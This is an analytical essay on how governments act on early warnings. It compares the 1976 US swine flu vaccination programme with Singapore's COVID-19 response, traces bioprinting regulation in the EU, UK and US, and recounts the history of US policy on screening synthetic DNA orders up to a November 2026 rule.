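Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, storing the vaccine is cheapest at 4 per cent, and vaccinating at once is cheapest at 10 per cent. A government that vaccinates at 10 per cent is right to do so, even though no pandemic will follow nine times out of ten. All three probabilities lie within the range of the advisers' private estimates, so they could agree that the threat was real while holding beliefs that called for different policies. Nobody noticed this because the advisers didn't mention any numbers.

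The answer also depends on the cost of delay. If late vaccination reduced the damage only from $6 billion to $5.2 billion, storing the vaccine would be better than vaccinating immediately as long as the probability of a pandemic was below about 23 per cent. Officials in 1976 therefore needed a good estimate of how fast the states could vaccinate people. Some sceptical state officials later claimed that they could have planned and completed the vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak, though this was never tested.

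The best plan can also change between March and October. By October the government has already spent the $100 million on vaccine. On the original figures, giving the vaccine is then better than storing it only if the chance of a pandemic is above about 6 per cent. A president who was right to plan in March to vaccinate, when the chance was 10 per cent, should store the vaccine in October if a summer without cases has cut the chance to 2 per cent.

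### The campaign and the halt

Ford's programme had no such point for reconsideration. Over the summer the manufacturers refused to release vaccine unless the federal government protected them against injury claims, and Ford signed a law giving them that protection on 12 August. Vaccination began on 1 October, though there had been no second outbreak anywhere. Ten days later three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after getting their injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. CDC staff had expected coincidental deaths of this kind, but had not prepared the states or the press for them.

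In the third week of November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is occasionally fatal. More reports followed, and a CDC survey of neurologists in eleven states suggested that vaccination raised the risk. Ford agreed to suspend the programme on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season. According to later data, a vaccinated person's risk of the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000 and the risk of death was 1 in 2 million, which implies roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Sencer and Millar argue that the benefit of vaccination would have far exceeded this risk if the virus had been spreading. They are probably right, but officials had gone ahead without asking what they would do if the virus did not spread.

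In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended formally re-evaluating any programme based on very limited data at fixed points. Sencer replied that officials had in effect held three reviews, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg counter that a review needs a list of assumptions to check, and that nobody had made one in March. The programme had assumed that one dose per person would be enough, which proved wrong for children, and that no liability law would be needed. They suggest that Sencer could have tied the start of vaccination to a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Instead, Ford's advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which gave him no grounds for changing course.

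Sencer and Millar argue that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious debate, and that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to modify or stop. Their claim that the CDC had played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because Sencer's memorandum cited the 1918 death toll among its opening facts. Both accounts come from interested parties. Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, removed Sencer in February 1977 and also commissioned Neustadt and Fineberg's account.

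That month Califano also showed that the decisions could be separated. After an ordinary influenza strain broke out in a Florida nursing home, he held a public meeting of experts. He then released a combined vaccine for people at high risk but kept in storage the vaccine that covered only swine influenza.

### What Singapore built after SARS

SARS caused serious illness in Singapore in 2003, but it spread slowly and mostly inside hospitals. The Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023) credits that experience with leading to two institutions: the National Public Health Laboratory, which opened in 2009, and the National Centre for Infectious Diseases, which was built with some spare capacity and opened in 2019. The health ministry also kept a contact-tracing team with systems developed from SARS. A colour-coded alert scale helped ministries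 coordinate their response to an outbreak, the Infectious Diseases Act gave them emergency powers, and senior decision-makers rehearsed crises in regular tabletop exercises. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* recounts that in the US, by contrast, planning before 1976 had mostly begun only after someone detected a new virus.

On 31 December 2019, Singapore's health ministry noticed media reports of severe pneumonia in Wuhan, China, and alerted emergency departments. The government raised the alert level from green to yellow on 21 January and set up a ministerial taskforce the next day. It confirmed its first case on 23 January. It raised the level to orange on 7 February, as cases appeared that tracers could not link to known ones. Officials could take all these steps without knowing how dangerous the disease was.

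The new laboratory quickly developed a test from the virus's published genome, and Harvard researchers called the country's contact tracing a "gold standard". But testing capacity was a weakness. At first, only ten hospital laboratories could test for the virus, each handling about 100 tests a day, and the ministry took a year to raise capacity to about 60,000 tests a day.

Singapore also took deliberate risks to secure vaccines early. Officials shortlisted two candidates from each of five technologies, and in June 2020 the government committed to Moderna's vaccine while it was still in mid-stage trials. Singapore could have lost its deposit, but a small country that waited for proof would have had to wait behind earlier buyers. By late August 2021, 80 per cent of the population had received two doses.

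Singapore's government recorded 1,711 deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2022. In *Stronger for the Next Pandemic*, health minister Ong (2023) added an estimated 2,000 deaths above the normal trend, for a total of over 3,700. The Prime Minister's Office prefers to cite the death rate among known cases, which was under 0.1 per cent, against about 1 per cent worldwide. That comparison is somewhat flattering, since a country that tests widely finds more mild cases.

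### Dormitories and masks

Singapore's worst failure was in the dormitories that housed about 300,000 migrant workers. When the first case appeared there on 8 February 2020, officials followed procedures written after SARS. They shared the prevailing view that people without symptoms could not spread the virus. Only the dormitory operators knew which block a worker lived in, and no one had a combined record of the workers who had seen doctors about coughs and fevers.

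Clusters emerged at the end of March. The government locked down two dormitories on 5 April, but within three days the virus had reached at least nine more, and a national lockdown began on 7 April. By the end of the year nearly half of the dormitory residents had caught COVID-19, though only two had died. The Singapore Prime Minister's Office concedes that officials should have tested samples of workers earlier. It also accepts that the long restrictions on workers' movements harmed their mental health, and that officials could have lifted some restrictions sooner.

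The government first advised that healthy people did not need masks. This followed WHO guidance, but the national stockpile was also too small for everyone to wear one daily. After investigators found that people could pass on the virus before they had symptoms, the government made masks compulsory in mid-April, about two months before the WHO changed its advice. The public saw this as a U-turn and trusted the government less. The Prime Minister's Office writes that, in hindsight, officials could have been less definitive and encouraged people to make their own masks.

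SARS had also shaped the wider plans. Officials had stockpiled equipment mainly for hospitals, and they expected a crisis to last months and supplies to keep arriving from abroad. The Infectious Diseases Act provided only for peacetime and emergencies, so Parliament had to pass temporary legislation for measures that fell between the two.

These admissions come from the government itself. Its *Release on White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023) says the White Paper draws on an internal review by Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service. The government did not publish that review and had to defend the choice in Parliament, according to the Singapore news site Mothership (2023), so outsiders cannot check what the White Paper left out. Some changes followed. The government reviewed its dormitory law so that one set of standards would cover all but very small dormitories. It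 also planned a dedicated public health centre, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore to Set Up Dedicated Center for Public Health*.

### Memory, powers and room to revise

Officials in both governments had an earlier disaster in mind. Ford's officials thought of the 1918 flu, which several of them knew from family stories and which had left no standing system for responding to a new virus. Singapore's officials thought of SARS, which was only 17 years in the past and had left behind laboratories, procedures and doctors who had treated SARS patients. But the officials who remembered 1918 mistook an uncertain threat for a deadly one, and those who remembered SARS wrongly expected a virus they could trace by its symptoms. Past disasters seem to have helped more by prompting governments to build institutions than by suggesting what the next outbreak would be like.

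Singapore's standing powers mattered because they let the government start with a modest step. It could raise the alert level by one colour and raise it again 17 days later. Ford needed money from Congress, then a liability law, then the cooperation of the states, so Sencer had good reason to make the threat sound as strong as he could. Ford had promised every American a vaccination, which cannot be reversed, before anyone knew whether the virus would return.

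The comparison is a little unfair to the Americans. Singapore is small, its people generally trust their government, and the disease it prepared for did arrive. If swine influenza had returned in the winter of 1976, Ford's 40 million vaccinations would have looked like foresight. Ordering the vaccine was defensible given what officials knew in March, even if a pandemic seemed fairly unlikely. Starting the injections in October is much harder to defend, because by then seven months of searching had found no second outbreak.

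## Bioprinting: expert scans and the rules that followed

Bioprinting, the printing of living tissue, has developed slowly enough that foresight bodies in several countries could study it long before most patients could encounter it, whereas officials have only weeks to act on a new virus. Regulators have meanwhile changed some of the relevant rules, but it is much harder to show that the studies led to the changes.

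A bioprinter builds tissue layer by layer from a "bioink", a mixture of living cells and a supporting material such as collagen, often with molecules that help the cells grow. *Bioprinting für medizinische Anwendungen* (Richter, 2025) describes the process. Operators start with a 3D computer model, which they can base on a scan of the patient, then choose an ink and a printer to suit the tissue. The most common printers push the ink through a nozzle in a continuous strand, while others deposit droplets or harden a liquid with light. Drug researchers already use printed tissue models. In the early 2020s, surgeons implanted a printed ear and a printed section of windpipe in clinical studies, but working organs are probably decades away, partly because thick tissue needs blood vessels to feed it.

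### The Delphi method

Two horizon scans of biological engineering show in detail how experts pick out early signs. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues reported the first scan's results in 2017 in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts score a set of items anonymously, learn what the others think and then score again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or talkative participant to sway the group.

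The 27 participants, all based in the UK or the US, first each submitted short summaries of two to five issues that might have a large effect on society over the next 20 years or so. The organisers told them that research usable for both good and harm was too broad a topic, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of one type of experiment were about right. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 70 issues.

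The participants then gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for suitability, which combined plausibility, novelty and potential impact. They also noted whether they had heard of the issue before. Because some people score more generously than others, the organisers converted each score to a z-score by subtracting that person's average score and dividing the result by the standard deviation of that person's scores (a measure of their spread).

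In an invented example, Ann's scores average 800 with a standard deviation of 50, and Ben's average 400 with a standard deviation of 200. Ann gives issue X 900 and issue Y 800, while Ben gives X 400 and Y 600. Y ranks higher on raw scores, averaging 700 against 650 for X. But Ann's score for X is two standard deviations above her average, while Ben's score for Y is only one above his. Their other scores equal their averages, so X ranks higher on z-scores, averaging 1 against 0.5 for Y. Without the conversion to z-scores, Ben would have more influence simply because he uses more of the scale.

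The organisers ranked the issues by average z-score and let participants keep any that were about to drop out, which left 34. Each participant looked into three or four of these, generally outside their own specialism, so that every discussion would include people who had checked the evidence but had not proposed the idea. In November 2016 the group met in Cambridge, discussed the issues one by one and scored them again in private. The top 20 became the final list after the group merged one issue into another and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces, which it considered outside the subject.

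The second scan, which Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, had 38 participants from six continents, 25 of whom attended the workshop in October 2019. The participants cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. To make it harder for the group to settle on comfortable ideas, the organisers required an issue's proposer to stay silent at the workshop until at least three others had spoken. They also secretly appointed two "devil's advocates" to propose more speculative issues, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine issues the devil's advocates proposed in the first round reached the shortlist, a higher rate than for the list as a whole.

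Critics of the Delphi method object that it can lend unjustified confidence to subjective judgements. Kemp and colleagues reply that structured judgement is better than nothing where data are missing, and cite a review that found a long-running Delphi study on health had been accurate on 14 of 18 issues. That result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether governments acted on the forecasts. Policymakers were also under-represented in the 2020 scan. And because a single score combines plausibility, novelty and impact, a minister reading the list cannot tell a likely but minor problem from an unlikely but severe one. The organisers considered separate scores but decided they would burden participants for little benefit.

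### What the scans said about printed tissue

The 2017 scan included printed body parts and tissue engineering among the issues likely to matter most in five to ten years. Wintle and colleagues noted that engineers had already built or grown transplantable bladders, windpipes, skin and other parts. They worried mainly that the cost of replacing worn-out parts indefinitely could overwhelm health systems, and that a new social divide could open between people who could afford to stay healthy and people who could not. They did not discuss how a regulator should approve a printed organ, although they called for a coordinated regulatory framework for engineered gut bacteria.

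The 2020 scan no longer listed printed organs. Its entry on replacement organs concerned genetically modified pigs, which the participants expected to matter only after more than ten years. Kemp and colleagues attribute the differences between the two lists to a broader definition of the field, new participants and changes in research. The scoring may also have contributed, because it favours novel issues. An unsolved problem can therefore drop off the list once experts are familiar with it. Governments that use scans like this to find new issues need another way to keep track of older ones.

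Kemp and colleagues also revisited the 2017 issues and described developments in four of the 20. In late 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes. Military agencies were still funding a good deal of bioengineering. Engineered plants had produced about 20 per cent more biomass in field conditions. Vaccine developers had adapted existing platforms to COVID-19. These examples suggest that the 2017 scan had picked real trends, but Kemp and colleagues did not systematically check all 20 issues, and none of the four developments was a new law.

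Wintle and colleagues wrote that early notice gives people time to prepare, but said they did not mean that earlier scans had caused later developments. The influence they could document was on research spending. A scan of Antarctic science led to plans that national programmes used to guide investment, and a UK research council drew on annual conservation scans for its strategy.

### Advice to parliaments and health officials

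Official bodies studied bioprinting more directly. The European Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, commissioned a project that began with a 2017 horizon-scanning report, listed in *3D Printing for Medical Recovery and Human Enhancement*, a page from the Austrian technology assessment institute ITA. The European Parliament's (2018) notice on the main study identified three trends: supply chains were becoming less centralised, manufacturers could customise devices on a large scale, and amateur "makers" were working outside traditional laboratories. The accompanying analysis for the European Parliament (2018) warned against adapting the rules in an "incoherent, piecemeal" way. The UK Parliament's research office published a briefing by Jackson (2020), *3D bioprinting in medicine*, which covered regulation as well as the science.

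Richter wrote the January 2025 brief for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, as part of its horizon scanning. Richter relied heavily on the British briefing and also cited the European study, which proves only that the warnings passed from one group of parliamentary advisers to another. Seven years after the European study, Richter concluded that it was still unclear whether existing law was sufficient, and suggested a fuller investigation that could help shape future rules.

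The WHO's *Imagining futures of 3D bioprinting* (2024) is the most international of these studies. It used scenarios instead of a Delphi ranking. Five experts sorted about 70 influences on the technology by impact and uncertainty, and picked the 24 that were high on both. From these they drew two broad questions: whether countries and companies would cooperate, and whether public health evidence would determine priorities. Combining the possible answers gave four scenarios for 2033. A larger group then considered what people could usefully do now, given all four.

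The group's first idea was for regulators to harmonise their requirements, so that developers in different countries would know what evidence they needed. It also discussed dual use, in which people use knowledge from legitimate research for harmful purposes, including military ones. The participants thought this less likely in a world where countries cooperated and followed public health priorities. They wanted clinicians' training to cover dual use, but they did not estimate the risk or propose any specific control.

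The larger group included staff from the medicines regulators of Austria, Brazil, Japan, the US and Zimbabwe, which should have helped the ideas reach people who could use them. But these staff attended as individuals. The WHO stated that the ideas were neither policy recommendations nor its official position, and no government had to respond to them.

### Neither quite a medicine nor a device

Most of this advice mentioned uncertain regulation. In the EU, the uncertainty arises because the law treats medicines and medical devices separately, and a bioprinted product can combine the two. Broadly, a medicine acts through the body's chemistry, by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, and a device acts physically, as an artificial hip does. Printed cartilage for a knee would do both, because its scaffold would bear weight while its living cells made new tissue. *Bioprinting and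 medical devices*, from the UK's national standards body, BSI, explains the usual test for such products. If the main therapeutic effect comes from the medicinal part, the whole product counts as a medicine, but the device part still needs an opinion from a notified body, an organisation that checks devices.

The formal classification of tissue with living cells is fairly clear. A 2007 regulation on advanced therapies classes engineered cells and tissues as medicines, and it treats the action of living cells as the main one whatever the scaffold does. A printed scaffold without cells is normally a device, but it can come under the rules for medicines when a laboratory adds a patient's cells. Richter notes that bioprinted products may also fall under the 2017 device regulation, which adds costs. The EU has applied that regulation since 2021, but many of the technical standards and guidance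 documents it depends on were still missing in early 2025.

The practical difficulty is greater than the legal one. *The regulatory challenge of 3D bioprinting* (Mladenovska, Choong and colleagues, 2023) points out that regulators designed their systems for mass-produced therapies. A factory can make thousands of identical tablets and destroy some in tests, but a hospital that prints one ear for one patient has no spare to test. *A 3D-bioprinting exemplar of the consequences of the regulatory requirements* (Hourd, Medcalf and colleagues, 2015) had already used bioprinting to examine how the rules affect customised manufacturing.

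A bioprinted product can reach patients in the EU by two routes. The European Medicines Agency can recommend it for EU-wide approval on the basis of clinical data, or a hospital can use a national exemption for a product made to order for a single patient. Richter expects the exemption to remain rare because the treating doctor must take on much of the responsibility. Some researchers therefore favour approving the process instead of each product. Regulators would treat the printer and its software as medical devices and check that the whole production method reliably gives safe results.

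The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also relied on its existing categories. Its 2017 guidance on printed medical devices did not cover products containing cells or tissue, which it said might need a different regulatory route. Engineered living tissue generally counts as a biological product, so its developer needs a licence based on evidence of safety and effectiveness. If a product combines cells with a scaffold, the FDA chooses which of its centres will lead the review based on how the product mainly works. US developers therefore have a route to approval, but they face the same difficulty in testing one-off products.

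### The UK's 2025 manufacturing rules

The UK has changed its law, but mainly on where companies may make medicines. A typical medicine comes from three to five factories, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects each one and lists it on the product's authorisation. Some new medicines last only minutes or hours, so staff have to make them beside the patient, perhaps at several hundred sites. MHRA's *Consultation on Point of Care manufacturing*, which opened in August 2021, warned that inspecting and listing every site might be impossible.

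*The Human Medicines (Amendment) (Modular Manufacture and Point of Care) Regulations 2025* provide another way to license these medicines. The manufacturer runs a central control site, which holds the licence, trains staff and keeps a master file on every place that makes the product. The regulations cover medicines made beside the patient and "modular" medicines, which are made in units that a company can relocate. They are binding, because nobody may make a modular medicine unless a manufacturer's licence specifies it. According to MHRA's *Decentralised Manufacturing* (2025), ministers signed the regulations on 23 January 2025 and they took effect on 23 July.

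Printed products can qualify if they are medicines. The 2021 consultation listed both 3D-printed and tissue-engineered products, and the final rules apply to medicines in every dosage form. The developer must first persuade the MHRA that the product belongs in the scheme. For the point-of-care route, the developer must show that staff can make the product only at or near the place where they will use it. For the modular route, the developer needs a reason connected with deployment. The developer must also show a benefit to patients, and lower cost alone is not enough. A printed tissue that needs long and complex testing before use, and can be stored until the results are ready, would not qualify for the point-of-care route. A printed limb or scaffold without cells would normally remain a device, which these rules do not cover.

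According to the consultation, the MHRA learned of the problem from developers, who had sent enquiries to its Innovation Office and asked for scientific advice. It also learned from its work with healthcare organisations and with an academic network on local manufacturing, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The consultation does not mention a horizon scan. Researchers therefore influenced the rules, but the documented influence came from direct contact with the regulator.

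Both scans raised the issue of small, scattered manufacturers making medicines without adequate quality control, and the later rules dealt with a similar problem. But the scans were mainly concerned with engineered microbes and with producers outside the established industry, while the MHRA was responding to companies that wanted a lawful way to supply hospitals. The missing citation does not rule out informal conversations between some participants and officials, but without one, the evidence shows only that the scans came before the rules, not that they influenced them.

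The rules took effect almost four years after the MHRA's consultation and about ten years after the article by Hourd and colleagues, if that article counts as a warning about the same problem. Opposition does not seem to have caused the delay. According to the MHRA's *Government response to consultation on proposals to support the regulation of medicines*, published in January 2023, 46 of 51 respondents agreed that the UK needed a new framework. The agency also promised to work with foreign regulators on manufacturing guidance for 3D printing, which some respondents had requested.

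### Can existing law stretch far enough?

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. Developers cannot escape the medicines rules just because those rules do not mention printing, and regulators know how to apply them. Even the UK's new scheme borrows the model of a central licensed site with many local ones from blood services, and the use of master files from vaccine makers. Printed organs are so far off that a detailed law written now might not suit the technology that is eventually used. Mladenovska and colleagues warn that overly tight rules could stifle useful products, though they add that prominent medical device failures have damaged public trust.

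Other experts see gaps in the rules. Mendis and Rutschman (2020), in *3D printing of body parts is coming fast*, argued that regulations were not ready. Policy@Manchester (2024), a university policy unit, urged the UK government to set up a working group and introduce rules that would help biomedical materials move from the laboratory to the clinic. It also called for common standards for producing and describing these materials. Richter raises questions that approving a medicine does not settle. If a printed organ fails, the patient may not know whether to sue the maker of the printer, the supplier of the ink or the hospital. It is also unclear who owns the organ.

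The two sides are partly answering different questions. Existing law already requires someone to approve a printed tissue before patients routinely receive it, but it is much less helpful on how to prove the quality of a single item or who is liable when it fails. The UK's experience supports the critics on one point, because the regulator concluded that its usual method of licensing factories might not work. But amending the existing medicines rules was enough to deal with that, so the UK didn't need a separate law on bioprinting.

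### A foresight body that advises on regulation

The UK also has a foresight body that recommends changes in regulation. The Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent expert committee set up in 2019, advises the government on how to bring in new technologies quickly and safely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned it to study engineering biology, the design of organisms and biological processes for practical uses. The council held a workshop with regulators, reviewed responses to an earlier call for evidence and interviewed ten people from business and academia. Its report, *The Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025), came out on 16 January, a week before ministers signed the new manufacturing regulations and too late to have prompted them.

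The council's main recommendation was to regulate products by their properties rather than by the technology used to make them. This is compatible with the proposal to approve bioprinting processes. The council objected to placing special restrictions on every product of a technology regardless of risk, but it accepted that a production method matters where it affects the product's safety, as it does in printed tissue.

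Three months later, in the UK government's *Governance of Engineering Biology* (2025), ministers responded to each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Response | Main reason or action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulate products by their properties, not their underlying technology | Partially accepted | Uses vary too much for one approach, and some technologies, such as DNA synthesis, may need their own measures |
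| 2 and 3. Companies should inform regulators early, and regulators should work together | Accepted in principle | An existing network of 12 regulators will continue, without a second one |
| 4.1. Explain biosecurity rules to the public | Accepted in principle | The government is developing a communication campaign |
| 4.2. Consider innovation when planning biosecurity rules | Accepted | An advisory panel and the Regulatory Innovation Office will help |
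| 5. Fit rules on sharing the benefits of genetic resources to the industry's needs | Accepted in principle | Departments will consult and train companies |
| 6. Encourage companies to commit formally to responsible innovation | Rejected | Voluntary guidance can avoid unnecessary burdens |

None of the scans or parliamentary briefs on bioprinting received a comparable reply. A department was waiting for the council's report, and the recommendations were specific enough for ministers to accept or refuse. The report's influence is less certain, because many of the actions in the response had begun before it appeared. The network of regulators dated from 2023 and the Regulatory Innovation Office from October 2024. Ministers did not promise any new binding rule.

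The council also limited its study to products that are no longer alive when they reach the market, such as chemicals made with engineered microbes. It left living products to a further report, so its advice did not address the particular problems of printed tissue.

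## Synthetic DNA: from scientists' warnings to screening rules

In their 2025 response to the Regulatory Horizons Council, ministers named DNA synthesis as a technology that might need its own measures. Scientists in the US had been asking for such measures for about twenty years. Their warning is easier to follow than the ones about printed tissue because it came with a specific remedy, which was for companies that sell DNA to check who is buying it and what they have ordered.

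Biologists order synthetic DNA online. They send a company a sequence of letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to them. Vaccine and drug research depends on this service, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus or toxin. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), one of the scientists, Eckard Wimmer, told the *New York Times* that they meant the work as a warning about terrorism.

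### What screening is and who pays for it

Suppliers screen both the customer and the ordered sequence. They confirm the customer's identity and look for warning signs, such as an unusual method of payment. They also use software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what the customer wants the DNA for. The supplier then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. Most matches have an innocent explanation, since laboratories that develop vaccines against dangerous viruses need pieces of those viruses.

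The specialist's time is expensive, and it doesn't get cheaper as DNA does. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that an order costs $200 to make and $10 on average to screen. A firm that screens must charge 5 per cent more than one that doesn't. If the manufacturing cost falls to $20 and screening still costs $10, the firm that screens must charge 50 per cent more. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the Washington think tank IFP, gives this growing price gap as a reason for government rules.

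In 2009, while a group of German firms was completing a code of conduct that relied on human experts, two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. It was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two firms withdrew the plan within months. That November they joined three competitors in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to have experts review worrying matches. Reputation mattered more than cost on that occasion, but only to firms that cared what other scientists thought of them.

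Voluntary screening spread widely. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found most US suppliers followed the government's guidance. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. High average coverage protects the public less than it seems to, because a malicious customer will look for suppliers that don't screen reliably.

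### From the first warnings to the 2010 guidance

George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, circulated one of the first proposals for universal screening in 2004. It included a clearing house to investigate suspicious orders and a way to cover the costs. That December, Congress passed a narrower law that made the unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law did not require anyone to check orders, and its definition of the virus was so broad that it arguably included the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies feared that they could commit a serious crime by filling an ordinary order.

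In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, showing how little checking there was. Six months later the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, produced the first full official assessment. The board recommended mandatory common standards for screening, customer checks and record keeping, and said federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that met them. It also called for repeal of the smallpox law. But it acknowledged that scientists disagreed about which sequences were dangerous and how best to screen for them.

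A working group of federal agencies took up the report in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidance over a law. Its members argued that officials could update guidance as the science changed, whereas a law would be hard to amend and would need a regulator to run it. HHS, the federal health department, issued the guidance in October 2010. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal article, no other national government had published such guidance.

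HHS asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to verify their customers and check orders against the pathogens and toxins that US law already controlled. Some commenters wanted a longer list, but HHS declined because no one had objective criteria for adding to it. A National Academies study that year confirmed that scientists could not yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the guidance as cheap and adaptable and advised against anything stricter. Other researchers doubted that the danger was growing much, because making a working virus takes practical skill as well as DNA.

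These were reasonable grounds for starting with guidance in 2010, but they do not explain why the guidance stayed the same for 13 years. The White House began a review in 2018, the year a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. The review lapsed, HHS restarted it in 2020, and the new version came out in October 2023. The agencies had preferred guidance partly because it would be easy to update, but nobody had a deadline for updating it.

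HHS (2023) extended the advice to RNA, to much shorter sequences and to the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's laboratory. It also advised suppliers to screen for harmful sequences outside the official lists as knowledge of such sequences improved.

State legislators had meanwhile tried to go further. A 2021 Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day, and Gronvall, who had opposed stricter oversight in 2010, testified in favour of it. The state's technology industry association objected that regulation should be left to the federal government, and the sponsors withdrew the bill. In 2022 California passed a milder law, which requires the California State University system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards.

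### A funding condition tied to an AI order

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, finally took up the board's idea of using federal research money. Officials worried that AI could make it easier to misuse biology, so the order required the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to set out how suppliers should screen, and funding agencies to make their grants conditional on buying from suppliers that complied. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024 and revised it in September.

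*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how the framework was to take effect in two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers would have to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. In October 2026 the threshold would fall to 50, and screening would cover more kinds of harmful sequence. Suppliers would only have to declare that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write technical specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design stress tests, but neither had finished when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

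Trump issued his own order on biological research on 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for preparedness, then posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a new version would follow. Laboratories and suppliers waited 18 months for it.

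Trump evidently did not object to screening, since he ordered stronger enforcement and coverage of privately funded research. Concern about AI had brought political backing to a 17-year-old recommendation. But it also led to DNA screening being included in a much larger order on AI, so screening lost its legal basis when that order was revoked.

### The November 2026 policy

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. It applies to everyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, including subcontractors. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter rules, describes the main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every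 order of 50 nucleotides or more, report the orders they flag and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

NIST will set the standards and test screening systems against them, and HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions. Until now, the government has relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance can also lead to a lawsuit for defrauding the government.

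These sanctions make the policy a binding rule for anyone who takes federal money. The policy came almost 20 years after the advisory board's report of December 2006 and 24 years after Wimmer's warning. The smallpox law came much sooner, but it punished people who made one virus and did not stop companies from selling them the parts. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, nearly two and a half years after the 2024 framework was due to start.

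Specialists welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in the journal *Science*, collects several reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected the policy to make misuse harder, though he found some of the key wording vague. Gronvall pointed out that the policy covers only newly sold machines and does not address other ways of altering organisms. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks.

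The largest gap is privately funded research. Companies and private foundations pay for an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens, and a supplier that serves only these customers can still skip screening. Trump's order aimed to close this gap, but the policy only encourages wider screening. A general duty on private sellers would normally need an act of Congress, which a president doesn't need to attach conditions to grants.

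Two bills would create a general duty to screen. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026), S. 3741, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write screening regulations. Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) presents it as a joint effort by a Republican and a Democrat. The House version is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. At least four earlier bills on gene synthesis, dating back to 2023, failed to create such a duty.

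Industry is unusually supportive of mandatory screening. DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a June 2026 open letter in favour of it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense, because they already pay for screening and a universal rule would make their cheaper rivals pay for it too. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* recommends such a rule on those grounds. Mehta and Hopkins caution that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so a badly designed rule could protect the firms that lobbied for it. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that a small supplier can buy a good system instead of building one.

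### Advice in the UK, a proposed law in the EU

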